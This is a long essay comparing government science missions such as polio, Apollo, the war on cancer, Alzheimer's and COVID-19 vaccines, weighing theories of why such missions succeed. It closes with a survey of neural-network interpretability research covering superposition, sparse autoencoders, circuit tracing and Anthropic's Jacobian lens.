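In 1997 President Bill Clinton called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years and announced a government Vaccine Research Center to work on it. The country missed that deadline too, but the centre's scientists later helped to design vaccines against COVID-19.

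### Alzheimer's disease and the 2025 deadline

Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring a national plan for Alzheimer's disease, and the government published the first version in May 2012. Its leading goal was to prevent and effectively treat the disease by 2025. GAO's *National Alzheimer's Project*, an audit for Congress from June 2026, shows annual research funding from NIH rising almost ninefold, from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024.

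#### The amyloid hypothesis

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta outside the nerve cells, and tangles of another protein, tau, inside them. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which dominated the field from the early 1990s, a build-up of amyloid triggers the spread of tau tangles and the death of nerve cells. If so, removing amyloid early enough should slow or prevent the disease.

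Genetics provided the best evidence for amyloid's role in Alzheimer's disease. Rare inherited mutations that increase the production of harmful forms of amyloid cause the disease in middle age. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene the body uses to make amyloid, and more than 90 per cent of them develop dementia if they live long enough.

There was also evidence against the amyloid hypothesis. Many older people have plenty of amyloid and no dementia, and tau tangles match the severity of symptoms more closely than amyloid does. Several drugs that reduced amyloid or blocked its production failed to help patients, and some made them worse. Supporters replied that the trials had treated patients too late or removed too little amyloid. This was reasonable, but it meant a failed trial could not easily refute the hypothesis.

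#### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two antibodies that clear amyloid finally slowed the disease. Their trials measured decline on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning, on which a higher score is worse:

| Drug | Patients | Length of trial | Worsening with drug | Worsening with placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 18 months | 1.21 points | 1.66 points | 27% |
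| Donanemab | 1,736 | 18 months | 1.72 points | 2.42 points | 29% |

If decline is steady, patients on lecanemab had declined as much after 18 months as those on placebo had after about 13. Some doctors doubt that a patient or family would notice this delay of roughly five months. Brain scans showed swelling in 13 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 24 per cent of those on donanemab. The swelling usually caused no symptoms but was occasionally fatal.

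These trials support the idea that amyloid contributes to the disease. They also suggest that it is not the whole cause, at least once symptoms have begun, because patients kept declining after the drugs had removed most of it. The FDA had already learned that amyloid can be an unreliable measure of whether a drug works. In 2021 the agency approved another antibody, aducanumab, because the drug cleared amyloid, although its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

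#### What existed when the date passed

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) acknowledges that the disease is "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". It cites the two approved drugs, blood tests for amyloid and tau, and more than 80 regions of the genome linked to the disease. The blood tests may be especially useful because doctors previously needed an expensive scan or a sample of spinal fluid.

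GAO found that the department had never set measurable short-term goals for the project as a whole. For some years the department published target dates for particular activities, but it stopped in 2020 because the work was burdensome and few people seemed interested. The public therefore knew the final result was due in 2025 but had little way to tell before then whether the project was on course.

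Researchers still don't know what kills the nerve cells, or at what stage a treatment could stop it. Two lines of work may help. The TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial, which was still under way in September 2026, is testing donanemab in people who have amyloid but no symptoms (Redacción Médica, *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento*, 2026). Another drug, diranersen, lowers tau rather than amyloid. In interim results, patients at one dose level declined 38 per cent less over 96 weeks, a difference of 1.09 points (Volpe, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, 2026). That is a larger effect than either amyloid drug achieved, but it comes from a smaller, earlier-stage trial, and a larger trial could show a smaller effect.

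### The COVID-19 vaccines, 2020

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was four years, for mumps (Salles, 2020). The American government's programme, Operation Warp Speed, had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021.

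Scientists had already made the discoveries needed for COVID-19 vaccines. "The speed is a reflection of years of work that went before," Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease specialist, said in the Associated Press article *Years of research laid groundwork for speedy COVID-19 shots*.

#### Messenger RNA

A cell makes a protein by reading a strand of messenger RNA, a temporary copy of a gene. If a vaccine delivers the right strand, the patient's cells make a viral protein and the immune system learns to recognise it. Manufacturers can adapt the vaccine to a new virus by changing the sequence, without growing the virus.

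For years this did not work well, because cells treat foreign RNA as a sign of infection. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed that a small chemical change to one of RNA's four building blocks largely prevented the reaction. They won a Nobel Prize in 2023. Other researchers had spent decades developing tiny fat particles that protect RNA from breaking down and carry it into cells.

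The German company CureVac left its RNA unmodified, and its vaccine was 48 per cent effective, about half the figure for the two leading vaccines. The lack of modification probably explains part of the gap, although CureVac also used a lower dose and tested its vaccine later, against newer variants.

#### The shape of the spike

Coronaviruses enter cells with a spike protein that changes shape as it joins the virus to a cell, but it can change too soon. The most useful antibodies recognise the earlier shape, so a vaccine that contains the later one trains the immune system on the wrong target.

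Researchers had learned this from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes severe chest infections in babies. Jason McLellan, Barney Graham and their colleagues found an antibody that held one of the virus's proteins in the earlier shape, and in 2013 they altered the protein so that it kept that shape without the antibody. They later stabilized the spike of another coronavirus, MERS, by replacing two of its building blocks with proline, which is stiffer. When the new sequence arrived, they made the same two changes. Graham and Kizzmekia Corbett then confirmed that the altered spike produced strong antibody responses in mice, as Medical Xpress' *Locking down shape-shifting spike protein aids development of COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) reports. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, nine weeks after the sequence appeared.

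#### Testing and production

The rest was expensive but familiar work. The government backed six vaccines based on three technologies, much as Groves had paid for several ways of separating uranium, and bought doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The trials produced results quickly because the disease was common. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and within months had counted 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which meant an efficacy of 95 per cent.

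The virus was also a much easier target than HIV, because most people recover from it and it mutates more slowly. Even so, the programme missed its goal, as manufacturers had released only about 64 million doses in the United States by the end of January 2021. Researchers have since tested messenger RNA vaccines against HIV.

### The missions side by side

| Mission | Goal and date | Main thing missing at the start | Result |
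|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine (1938) | A vaccine, with no date | A way to grow the virus outside nervous tissue | Effective vaccine in 1955 |
| Manhattan Project (1942) | A bomb in time for use in the war | Nuclear measurements and a way to detonate plutonium | Two types of bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo (1961) | A Moon landing by the end of the decade | A stable large engine and practice at docking | Landing in 1969 |
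| War on cancer (1971) | A cure by 1976, in the campaigners' version | The genes that cause cancer | Date missed; targeted drugs decades later |
| Fifth Generation (1982) | A parallel inference computer in ten years | A way for computers to acquire knowledge | Prototypes built, but few users |
| AIDS vaccine (1984) | A vaccine ready for testing in about two years | A way to produce broadly neutralising antibodies | No effective vaccine by 2026 |
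| Alzheimer's plan (2012) | Prevention and effective treatment by 2025 | An account of what kills nerve cells | Two drugs that modestly slow decline |
| COVID-19 vaccines (2020) | 300 million US doses by January 2021 | Trials and factories | Vaccines in 11 months; fewer doses than planned |

The choice of cases can influence any rule drawn from this table. AIDS is the clearest example. Casadevall and Fang listed the development of AIDS drugs among the missions that succeeded because the basic science was in place. If they had instead chosen the effort to develop a vaccine in the same decade, they would have counted AIDS as a failure.

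Famous cases are also unusual. People remember the Moon landing and the war on cancer because they received so much money and publicity, while hundreds of smaller programmes ended with little notice. If most of those smaller programmes had clear theories behind them and failed anyway, the table would make theory look more important than it is.

Another weakness of the column of missing discoveries is that historians fill it in afterwards. Once the polio vaccine worked, it was obvious that the obstacle had been growing the virus, but experts in 1938 might have named a different obstacle. For Alzheimer's disease, the entry is still partly a guess.

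Eight cases are too few to separate competing explanations. Suppose three things might matter: whether there was a theory, whether tests gave quick results, and whether money was plentiful. These can combine in eight ways, which leaves an average of one case for each. A fairer test would start with every mission a government announced over some period, and judge what scientists knew from documents written before the outcome was known.

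## Explanations of why some missions succeed

Economists and other science policy scholars have looked beyond a handful of famous cases by comparing whole fields of research or tracing more than a hundred drugs back to the early work they depended on. A government choosing its next mission needs an explanation it can apply before anyone knows the result.

### Nelson's question about the Moon and the ghetto

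After Apollo, Americans often asked why a country that could put people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor inner cities. Some technologists thought it could. In 1965 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had coined the term "technological fix" for an engineering solution that bypasses a social or political problem. Weinberg argued that big science could supply a new "Apollo project" for such problems (Johnston, 2018).

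In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson argued that for many problems nobody had the know-how, meaning the techniques and understanding that people have built up for meeting their needs. He thought that the usual explanations, a lack of political will and poor organisation, mattered too. Know-how has grown enormously over two centuries, but very unevenly. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts medicine, which can now prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple, with the education of children, where Nelson sees little progress.

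Some missions succeed partly because experiments are easier in their fields. A chemist can change one atom in a compound, test it again the next week and expect another laboratory to get the same result. A researcher who tries a new teaching method cannot hold the teacher, the pupils and their homes constant, so it is hard to tell what caused any change in results or whether the method will work elsewhere.

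Nelson's argument is circular if the only evidence of weak know-how is that a mission failed. But a planner can look at a field's recent progress before committing money, and for cancer in 1971 this would have been a fairly good guide. Treatment of childhood leukaemia was improving quickly and kept improving, while survival for cancers that had spread to distant organs barely changed for another 20 years. Recent progress would have been a poor guide for polio, since the record of the 1930s gave no sign of the success of 1949.

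### Three rules for technological fixes

Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, later proposed three tests for deciding where research is likely to help. In ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz says they should help to identify problems on which more research would bring rapid progress. He therefore meant them as a forecast. Sarewitz and Nelson (2008), in *Three rules for technological fixes*, illustrate the rules by comparing vaccination with teaching children to read:

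| Rule | Vaccination | Teaching reading |
|---|---|---|
| The technology itself contains most of the cause and effect that links the problem to the solution | An effective vaccine produces immunity in almost any clinic | Success depends heavily on the teacher, the pupils and the school |
| People can judge the effects by measures that few dispute | Doctors can count infections | Researchers have not agreed on which approach works best |
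| Research improves a standard technical core that already exists | New vaccines build on established ways of making and testing older ones | There is no standard method for everyone to improve |

The first rule matters because a solution that meets it requires less change from other people. A nurse can give a vaccine without understanding immunology, because the patient's immune system produces the protection. A reading scheme works only through what a teacher does with it every day, so a government can buy one without improving children's reading.

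The second rule can be hard to satisfy even when the goal is to build a machine. *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) reports that the organisers of the Automotive X Prize, a competition for highly fuel-efficient cars, revised the criteria for winning several times.

Vaccines are also a hard test of the rules. In 1984 a planner would probably have given an AIDS vaccine good marks on all three. A working vaccine would have protected people with little change in their behaviour, doctors could count infections, and manufacturers had established methods to build on. A polio vaccine would have scored about the same in 1938. Yet the polio mission produced an effective vaccine in 17 years, while the AIDS mission has not produced one in 42. A planner can use the rules to judge how useful a vaccine will be once it exists, but not whether anyone can make it. Sarewitz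 and Nelson could reply that the AIDS mission broke the first rule because no known vaccine produced the right immune response, but on that strict reading the polio mission broke it too.

The first rule would have been more useful to the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project, because an outsider could have seen in 1982 that no one had shown that faster inference would lead to intelligent behaviour.

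Sarewitz and Nelson concluded that climate research should concentrate on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, rather than on energy sources with low or no emissions. Over the next ten years the price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent, while air-capture machines still remove far less than a thousandth of annual emissions. Their conclusion was about where extra research would help most, and air capture never received comparable support, so these results don't quite show that they were wrong.

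But the same rules could have favoured solar power. A panel generates electricity whoever owns it, a meter records the output, and the silicon cell was already a standard technology. People can apply the rules to the same problem and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they describe the task as making a better panel or replacing the world's energy system.

### Missions with one customer and missions with many

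Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue in *Technology policy and global warming* that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for climate policy, mainly because in both cases the government was effectively the only customer. It paid for the bomb and the Moon rocket, decided when they were good enough, and used them itself, so each mission was over once the technology worked.

Climate technologies need many buyers, from power companies to dairy farmers, and most of these buyers already own something that works. The first version of a new technology is usually expensive and unreliable. It improves as people use it and manufacturers learn from the faults, but few people want to be the first to buy. Fossil fuels are also too cheap, since their price leaves out the damage they cause, and this makes the alternatives less attractive. Mowery and colleagues therefore want governments to tax or limit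 emissions and to subsidise some early buyers, as Germany did for rooftop solar panels.

A planner can check most of this at the start by asking who has to adopt the technology, what they use now and who will pay. The answers would have been a useful warning about the Fifth Generation computers, which few people adopted. Governments removed much of the uncertainty about the COVID-19 vaccines by ordering them in advance.

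Close attention to users also has drawbacks. Farmers have long strongly influenced public agricultural research in the United States, which has helped get useful results onto farms. But Mowery and colleagues note that the research stations concentrated on quick practical benefits and were slow to see the importance of biotechnology in the 1970s and 1980s.

The number of customers explains much of what happens after researchers succeed, but little about whether they will succeed. An AIDS vaccine would have had eager buyers at any time since 1984, but researchers have yet to develop an effective one.

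### Measuring a field's maturity from its publications

Fred Ledley, Laura McNamee and their colleagues at Bentley University in Massachusetts have tried to measure scientific readiness directly. They count the papers published on a drug's target, usually the molecule in the body on which the drug acts. Papers on a new target typically appear slowly at first, then multiply exponentially, and eventually grow more slowly. The group fits this curve to the total:

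log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the limit that the total approaches, r sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the midpoint. The group marks two dates on the curve: the "initiation" point, t₀ − 1.32/r, when the growth of log N accelerates most sharply, and the "established" point, t₀ + 1.32/r, when it slows most sharply.

Suppose a field will eventually produce 10,000 papers and takes 25 years to go from initiation to establishment. It has about 7 papers at initiation and about 1,400 when established. Most of its papers are still to come at that point, but the exponential growth is over. The group suggests that growth slows because researchers have answered many of the questions that made the biology unpredictable.

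McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, applied the method to 138 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. They could not identify a target for 17 of the drugs, and for another 19 the publications did not fit the curve. The remaining 102 gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median year of initiation | 1974 |
| Median time from initiation to the established point | 25 years |
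| Median time from initiation to approval | 36 years |
| Drugs approved before the established point | 0 of 102 |
| Drugs that entered clinical trials before that point | 29 of 102 |
| Average time from first trial to approval, if trials began before that point | 11.5 years |
| Average time from first trial to approval, if trials began after it | 8.5 years |

The zero is striking, but the sample contains only drugs that succeeded. If nearly all failed drugs also had established targets, an investor would learn very little from the threshold. The method also excluded 19 drugs that did not fit the curve. Some of their fields may still have been growing exponentially when the FDA approved the drugs, which would make them exceptions to the pattern. McNamee and colleagues say that researchers need to study failed drugs too, and they do not claim that maturity causes success.

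*Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) describes an earlier study of more than $5 billion invested in gene therapy companies before 2012. Most of the money went into methods that had not reached the midpoint of their maturation curve, and none of the investments led to a product. This supports the idea that investors can move too early, although the evidence comes from a single field.

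After the National Cancer Act, approvals of cancer drugs began to rise about 16 years later than funding did. McNamee and Ledley attribute this delay to the time the discoveries of the 1970s needed to mature. The long route from the src experiment to imatinib fits their explanation. But the slowing of publications could be a result of progress towards a drug rather than a sign that the field is ready for one.

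The curve's biggest weakness for planning missions is that the established point depends on when growth in publications slows, which McNamee and Ledley acknowledge they cannot predict. They could not fit the curve to three young fields, including synthetic biology, because the number of papers was still growing exponentially. Congress could not have used the method in 1971 to estimate how long cancer genes would take to become useful drug targets, because biologists had hardly begun to publish on them.

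### When practice comes before theory

The same research contains good evidence that a mature theory is not always necessary. McNamee and Ledley divided 138 cancer drugs by how scientists had found them. Scientists had found 65 by screening compounds for a useful effect, such as killing cancer cells, without needing to know how they worked. The FDA approved 44 of these (68 per cent) before the related field was established. The other 73 were drugs designed for a known target or biological products such as antibodies, and the FDA approved only 10 of them (14 per cent) that early.

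Vaccination began without a full explanation of why it worked. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Doctors also combined leukaemia drugs, and engineers stabilised the F-1 rocket engine, without fully understanding why their methods worked.

These people had a way to try something and see the result. A planner can work out in advance how many trials researchers can run and how long each will take. The F-1's engineers could run many tests and see the result of each within seconds. HIV vaccine researchers managed only eight large trials in 25 years, so they could not hope to find a vaccine by trial alone and depended much more on theory to choose what to test.

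Quick tests help only if they measure the right thing, and the monkey tests of the mosaic HIV vaccine did not. The speed of testing still explains the difference between the F-1 and the AIDS vaccine better than the three rules do. But it would not have shown in 1938 that polio was a good prospect, because researchers gained a quick test only through the discovery that made the vaccine possible.

### Missions that create the science they lack

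Other scholars reject the idea that a government should wait for a field to mature. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that ambitious public missions can create new technologies and markets as well as correct failures in existing markets. On this view, gaps in the science are a reason to fund more research within the mission.

American computing is a strong example. Mowery and colleagues describe how military agencies paid for much of the early work on computers and semiconductors after 1945, when both technologies were at an early stage. They compare this arrangement, which relied heavily on contracts, to the war on cancer. It nevertheless helped to create the semiconductor, computer hardware and software industries, which later combined to produce the internet. Foray and colleagues add that the Defense Department has been the main supporter of research in several scientific fields since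 1945, and often of graduate training in them.

Several features made this programme less of a gamble than a search for one cancer virus. No single agency controlled the strategy, so researchers could explore many alternatives. The armed forces bought early products at high prices, which gave manufacturers money and experience. The programme also had decades to produce results and no single deadline.

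The agencies knew what they wanted the machines for, such as helping to design nuclear weapons or coordinate air defence. Britain's health department lacked this kind of knowledge when it became a customer for medical research. In 1971, the year of the National Cancer Act, an official report by Lord Rothschild recommended that government departments commission research as customers. The government moved a substantial part of the Medical Research Council's money to the health department, which was supposed to decide what research it needed. The department lacked the expertise to do this, and the government abandoned the arrangement for medical research in 1981.

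Computing shows that a mission can begin with an immature science and help to build it, and the cancer programme did something similar for molecular biology. But planners can't use either case to predict which discoveries will come, or when. Supporters can also point to useful by-products of almost any large programme, such as the engineers trained by the Fifth Generation project, so if every by-product counts as success, no result could show that a mission was a mistake.

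### Predicting success before the result is known

A technology's maturity is much easier to recognise afterwards. In *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kiszewski, Galkina Cleary and colleagues (2021) applied the publication method to vaccine technologies. They published the article in March 2021, after messenger RNA vaccines had succeeded, and wrote that research on this technology was "just now achieving" the maturity associated with successful products. They also suggested that a less mature technology could be good enough for a vaccine, because a vaccine may need to produce less protein in the body than a drug does.

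Both suggestions are reasonable, but if the vaccines had failed, the same curve could have explained that too, because the technology was only just reaching the threshold. Kiszewski and colleagues cite an economic model, prepared for an international vaccine fund, that assumed a substantially higher risk of failure for technologies that had never produced a licensed vaccine, which was true of messenger RNA in early 2020.

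*Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (Arabi and Hutchins, 2026) used a statistical model to estimate which research topics would lead to approved drugs. Arabi and Hutchins grouped biomedical papers into topics according to which papers cited one another, and used only the information available in each past year. The model flagged the topics behind about 80 per cent of 99 approved drugs before approval, and about 65 per cent at least eight years before. This was an easier test than predicting new cases, because the researchers had used approvals from the same period to build the model. But the model also flagged, before approval, eight of ten best-selling drugs from outside that data.

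A rapid recent increase in papers was one of the strongest signs that a drug was coming. This can be true even though the Bentley group found that drugs arrive after growth has slowed, because a broad field may be slowing down while scientists rush into one promising topic within it.

The model was much worse at separating success from failure within a promising topic. Arabi and Hutchins examined 21 drugs that had looked good in early trials and then failed, and the model had flagged the topics of 13 of them as promising. One was iniparib, a cancer drug that failed even though two others in its class, olaparib and niraparib, later succeeded.

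False alarms would also be common, because few topics ever produce a drug. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 topics will produce one, and that a model flags 80 of these along with 15 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 1,565 topics, of which only one in 20 would produce a drug. A government that funds many projects could still benefit from such a list, since this success rate is five times that of choosing at random. The list would help far less with a mission like the 1964 virus programme, whose whole plan depended on one particular discovery.

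## How much researchers understand about the inside of neural networks

In 1971 researchers did not know which genes cause cancer, but they knew that bodies are made of cells and that cells contain genes. Interpretability researchers can read and change every number inside the networks they study, but they disagree about what a network's basic parts are. Much of their work since 2020 has been a search for those parts. Some researchers look for them in single neurons, and others look in patterns spread across many neurons.

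### Why one neuron can respond to cats and cars

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The output is called its activation. Neurons form layers, and each layer uses the outputs of earlier ones. Language models also have attention layers, which carry information from one word to another.

Some neurons in a network seem to stand for one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Networks would be easy to read if every neuron did. But *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that researchers studying an image-recognition network found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic, which means they have several meanings. An engineer who switched this one off to stop the network recognising cars might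 also damage its recognition of cats.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. If every concept needed its own neuron, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. It can represent more if each concept, or feature, is a combination of activations instead. Suppose that two neurons have to keep track of three features. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

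cat = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers in each pair are the activations of the first and second neurons. A picture of a cat produces the activations (1, 0). To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies these activations by the feature's two numbers and adds the results. This gives 1 for the cat and −0.5 for both the car and the tree. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves only the cat.

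A picture of a cat and a car produces activations of (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer detects both at half strength. If all three features appear, their activations cancel out and the network detects nothing, so superposition works only if features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, two or more will coincide in about 3 pictures out of 10,000, so storing three features in two neurons causes few errors. But neither neuron has a single meaning, since the first one's activation depends on all three features.

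### How a sparse autoencoder works

If networks store features in this way, researchers need to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do so. It takes the activations x from one layer, computes the strengths f of a large number of possible features, and then uses those strengths to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder learns W, D, b and c in training, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. There are many more features than activations, often eight times as many. In the original version, training minimises this loss:

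L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, so the autoencoder does better if it uses few of them at a time. λ sets the weight of the second term.

The second term is necessary because there are many ways to rebuild the same activations. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so one unit of cat gives exactly (1, 0), and so do two units of cat plus one each of car and tree. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so training with this term favors the first, which is correct.

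But training favours descriptions that use few features, and these may not be the features the network uses. If cats and cars often appeared together, a single "cat with car" feature could replace two separate ones. The autoencoder could then learn that combination even if the rest of the network treated cats and cars separately.

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would supply a stable list of a network's basic units. In an early test in 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scored how clearly neurons and autoencoder features in a small language model represented something, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12. The researchers wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models seemed to be engineering rather than science. If so, interpretability was close to ready for a mission in Spiegelman's sense.

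### The tests of 2025 and 2026

A list of a neural network's basic units should not depend on who makes it. In 2025 one group reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and their colleagues concluded that the method does not find a single standard, or "canonical", set of units. *The Story So Far*, an overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model.

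Features can also change with the size of the dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two common faults. In splitting, one feature breaks up into several narrower ones. In absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases, so a feature for animals might not activate when the text mentions a dog. A safety monitor that relied on the animal feature would then miss dogs, even though the feature's label would still look right.

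Researchers also compared sparse autoencoders with probes, which are much simpler. To train a probe, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a classifier to the model's activations. If autoencoder features are the network's real units, a few of them should be enough to classify the examples well. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and their colleagues as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples often do better. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also published negative results from practical tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the laboratory announced in March 2025 that it was giving this line of research lower priority.

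A sparse autoencoder's features may be real even if it performs worse than a probe, because the probe has the advantage of being trained with labels. The autoencoder may still help when researchers don't know what to look for. But they then need another way to tell whether its features are real, and the usual tests turned out to be poor at this.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed either the directions of the features, or the pattern of when they were active, at random values:

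| Test | Partly random version | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few features work as a probe | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How well editing features changes the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Trained autoencoders may still have learned something that these tests don't measure. But a high score is not good evidence that they have, because a partly random dictionary scores almost as high.

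*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that appeared to predict the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Cancer researchers had a similar warning when George Todaro detected the supposed sign of a leukaemia virus in normal tissue.

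### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Other researchers have had more success with the narrower question of how a model carries out one particular task. They look for a circuit, a small part of the network that does most of the computation for that task. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used learned features to trace circuits in Claude. In one case the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Given Dallas, for example, it has to identify the state as Texas before it can answer Austin.

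Arora and colleagues repeated this study in Llama, Meta's openly available model, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. They again found small groups of neurons that carried out separate steps, such as identifying the state from the city, and they could alter the answer by changing those neurons. The explanation is more credible because both methods support it.

They also tested the approach on grammar. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. The researchers estimated how much each neuron affected this preference and kept the most influential ones. They then replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages and calculated how much of the preference was left:

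faithfulness = (C − N) / (M − N)

Here M is the whole model's preference for the correct verb, C is the preference when only the circuit works normally, and N is the preference when every neuron is set to its average. If M is 5, C is 4.8 and N is 1, the circuit accounts for 95 per cent of the effect. The researchers also disabled the circuit and left the other neurons alone, to see whether the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests.

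Arora and colleagues improved on earlier work partly by measuring at a different point. Earlier researchers had measured the output of a layer of neurons after the model mixed their activations. Measuring before the mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller, so the belief that neurons were hopelessly tangled had rested partly on where researchers measured. Still, a circuit like this explains a choice between two verbs in sentences built from a few templates, and most of what a model does is much less regular.

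OpenAI tried training models to have simpler circuits by keeping most of their weights at zero. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares the results with a well-known circuit from 2022. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the neurons. In OpenAI's sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The drawback is that researchers are explaining models built to be easy to explain, rather than the models people use.

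### Unspoken words inside Claude

One of the strongest results of 2026 came from Anthropic, which described a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers wanted to know which words the activations in the middle of a model make it more likely to say. They measured how a small change at one layer would alter the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the answer over a thousand texts. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text. The result for each layer is a table of numbers, J, which they use to give every word in the vocabulary a score:

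scores = W J h

Here h is the list of activations, and W is the set of weights the model uses to turn its final activations into words. The formula leaves out a step that rescales the numbers. The words with the highest scores are those the activations tend to make the model say, either immediately or later.

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scored highly partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that all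 four answers changed to the correct ones for China. The model evidently used the same representation of the country for each question.

A larger experiment tested whether these word directions have a special role. The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item in one of three ways, and counted how often the new item became one of the model's five likeliest answers:

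| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept's usual representation made up of word directions | 59% |
| The rest of that representation | 5% |

The part made up of word directions accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation, yet it influenced the answer far more than the rest did. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect.

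The lens captures only a small part of what goes on in the network. Word directions never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers removed the most active ones, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. This suggests that much of its grammar and routine recall depends on activity the lens does not detect. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly meaningless words. It also works poorly for concepts that take more than one word, such as "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read.

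### The argument over whether networks are already legible

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. He now thinks he misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, he concluded that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

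Cammarata's main experiment used InceptionV1, the image network where researchers first studied polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged that 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons were now easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for broader categories, with one neuron covering many kinds of car that larger versions kept apart. These versions did not mix unrelated things the most, as they should have if a shortage of neurons forces a network to do so.

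He makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Neurons often appear to be exceptions because their jobs grow during training. One that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

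These percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata admits that the figure changes with the threshold. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have since improved, but the standard of judgement has also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is real.

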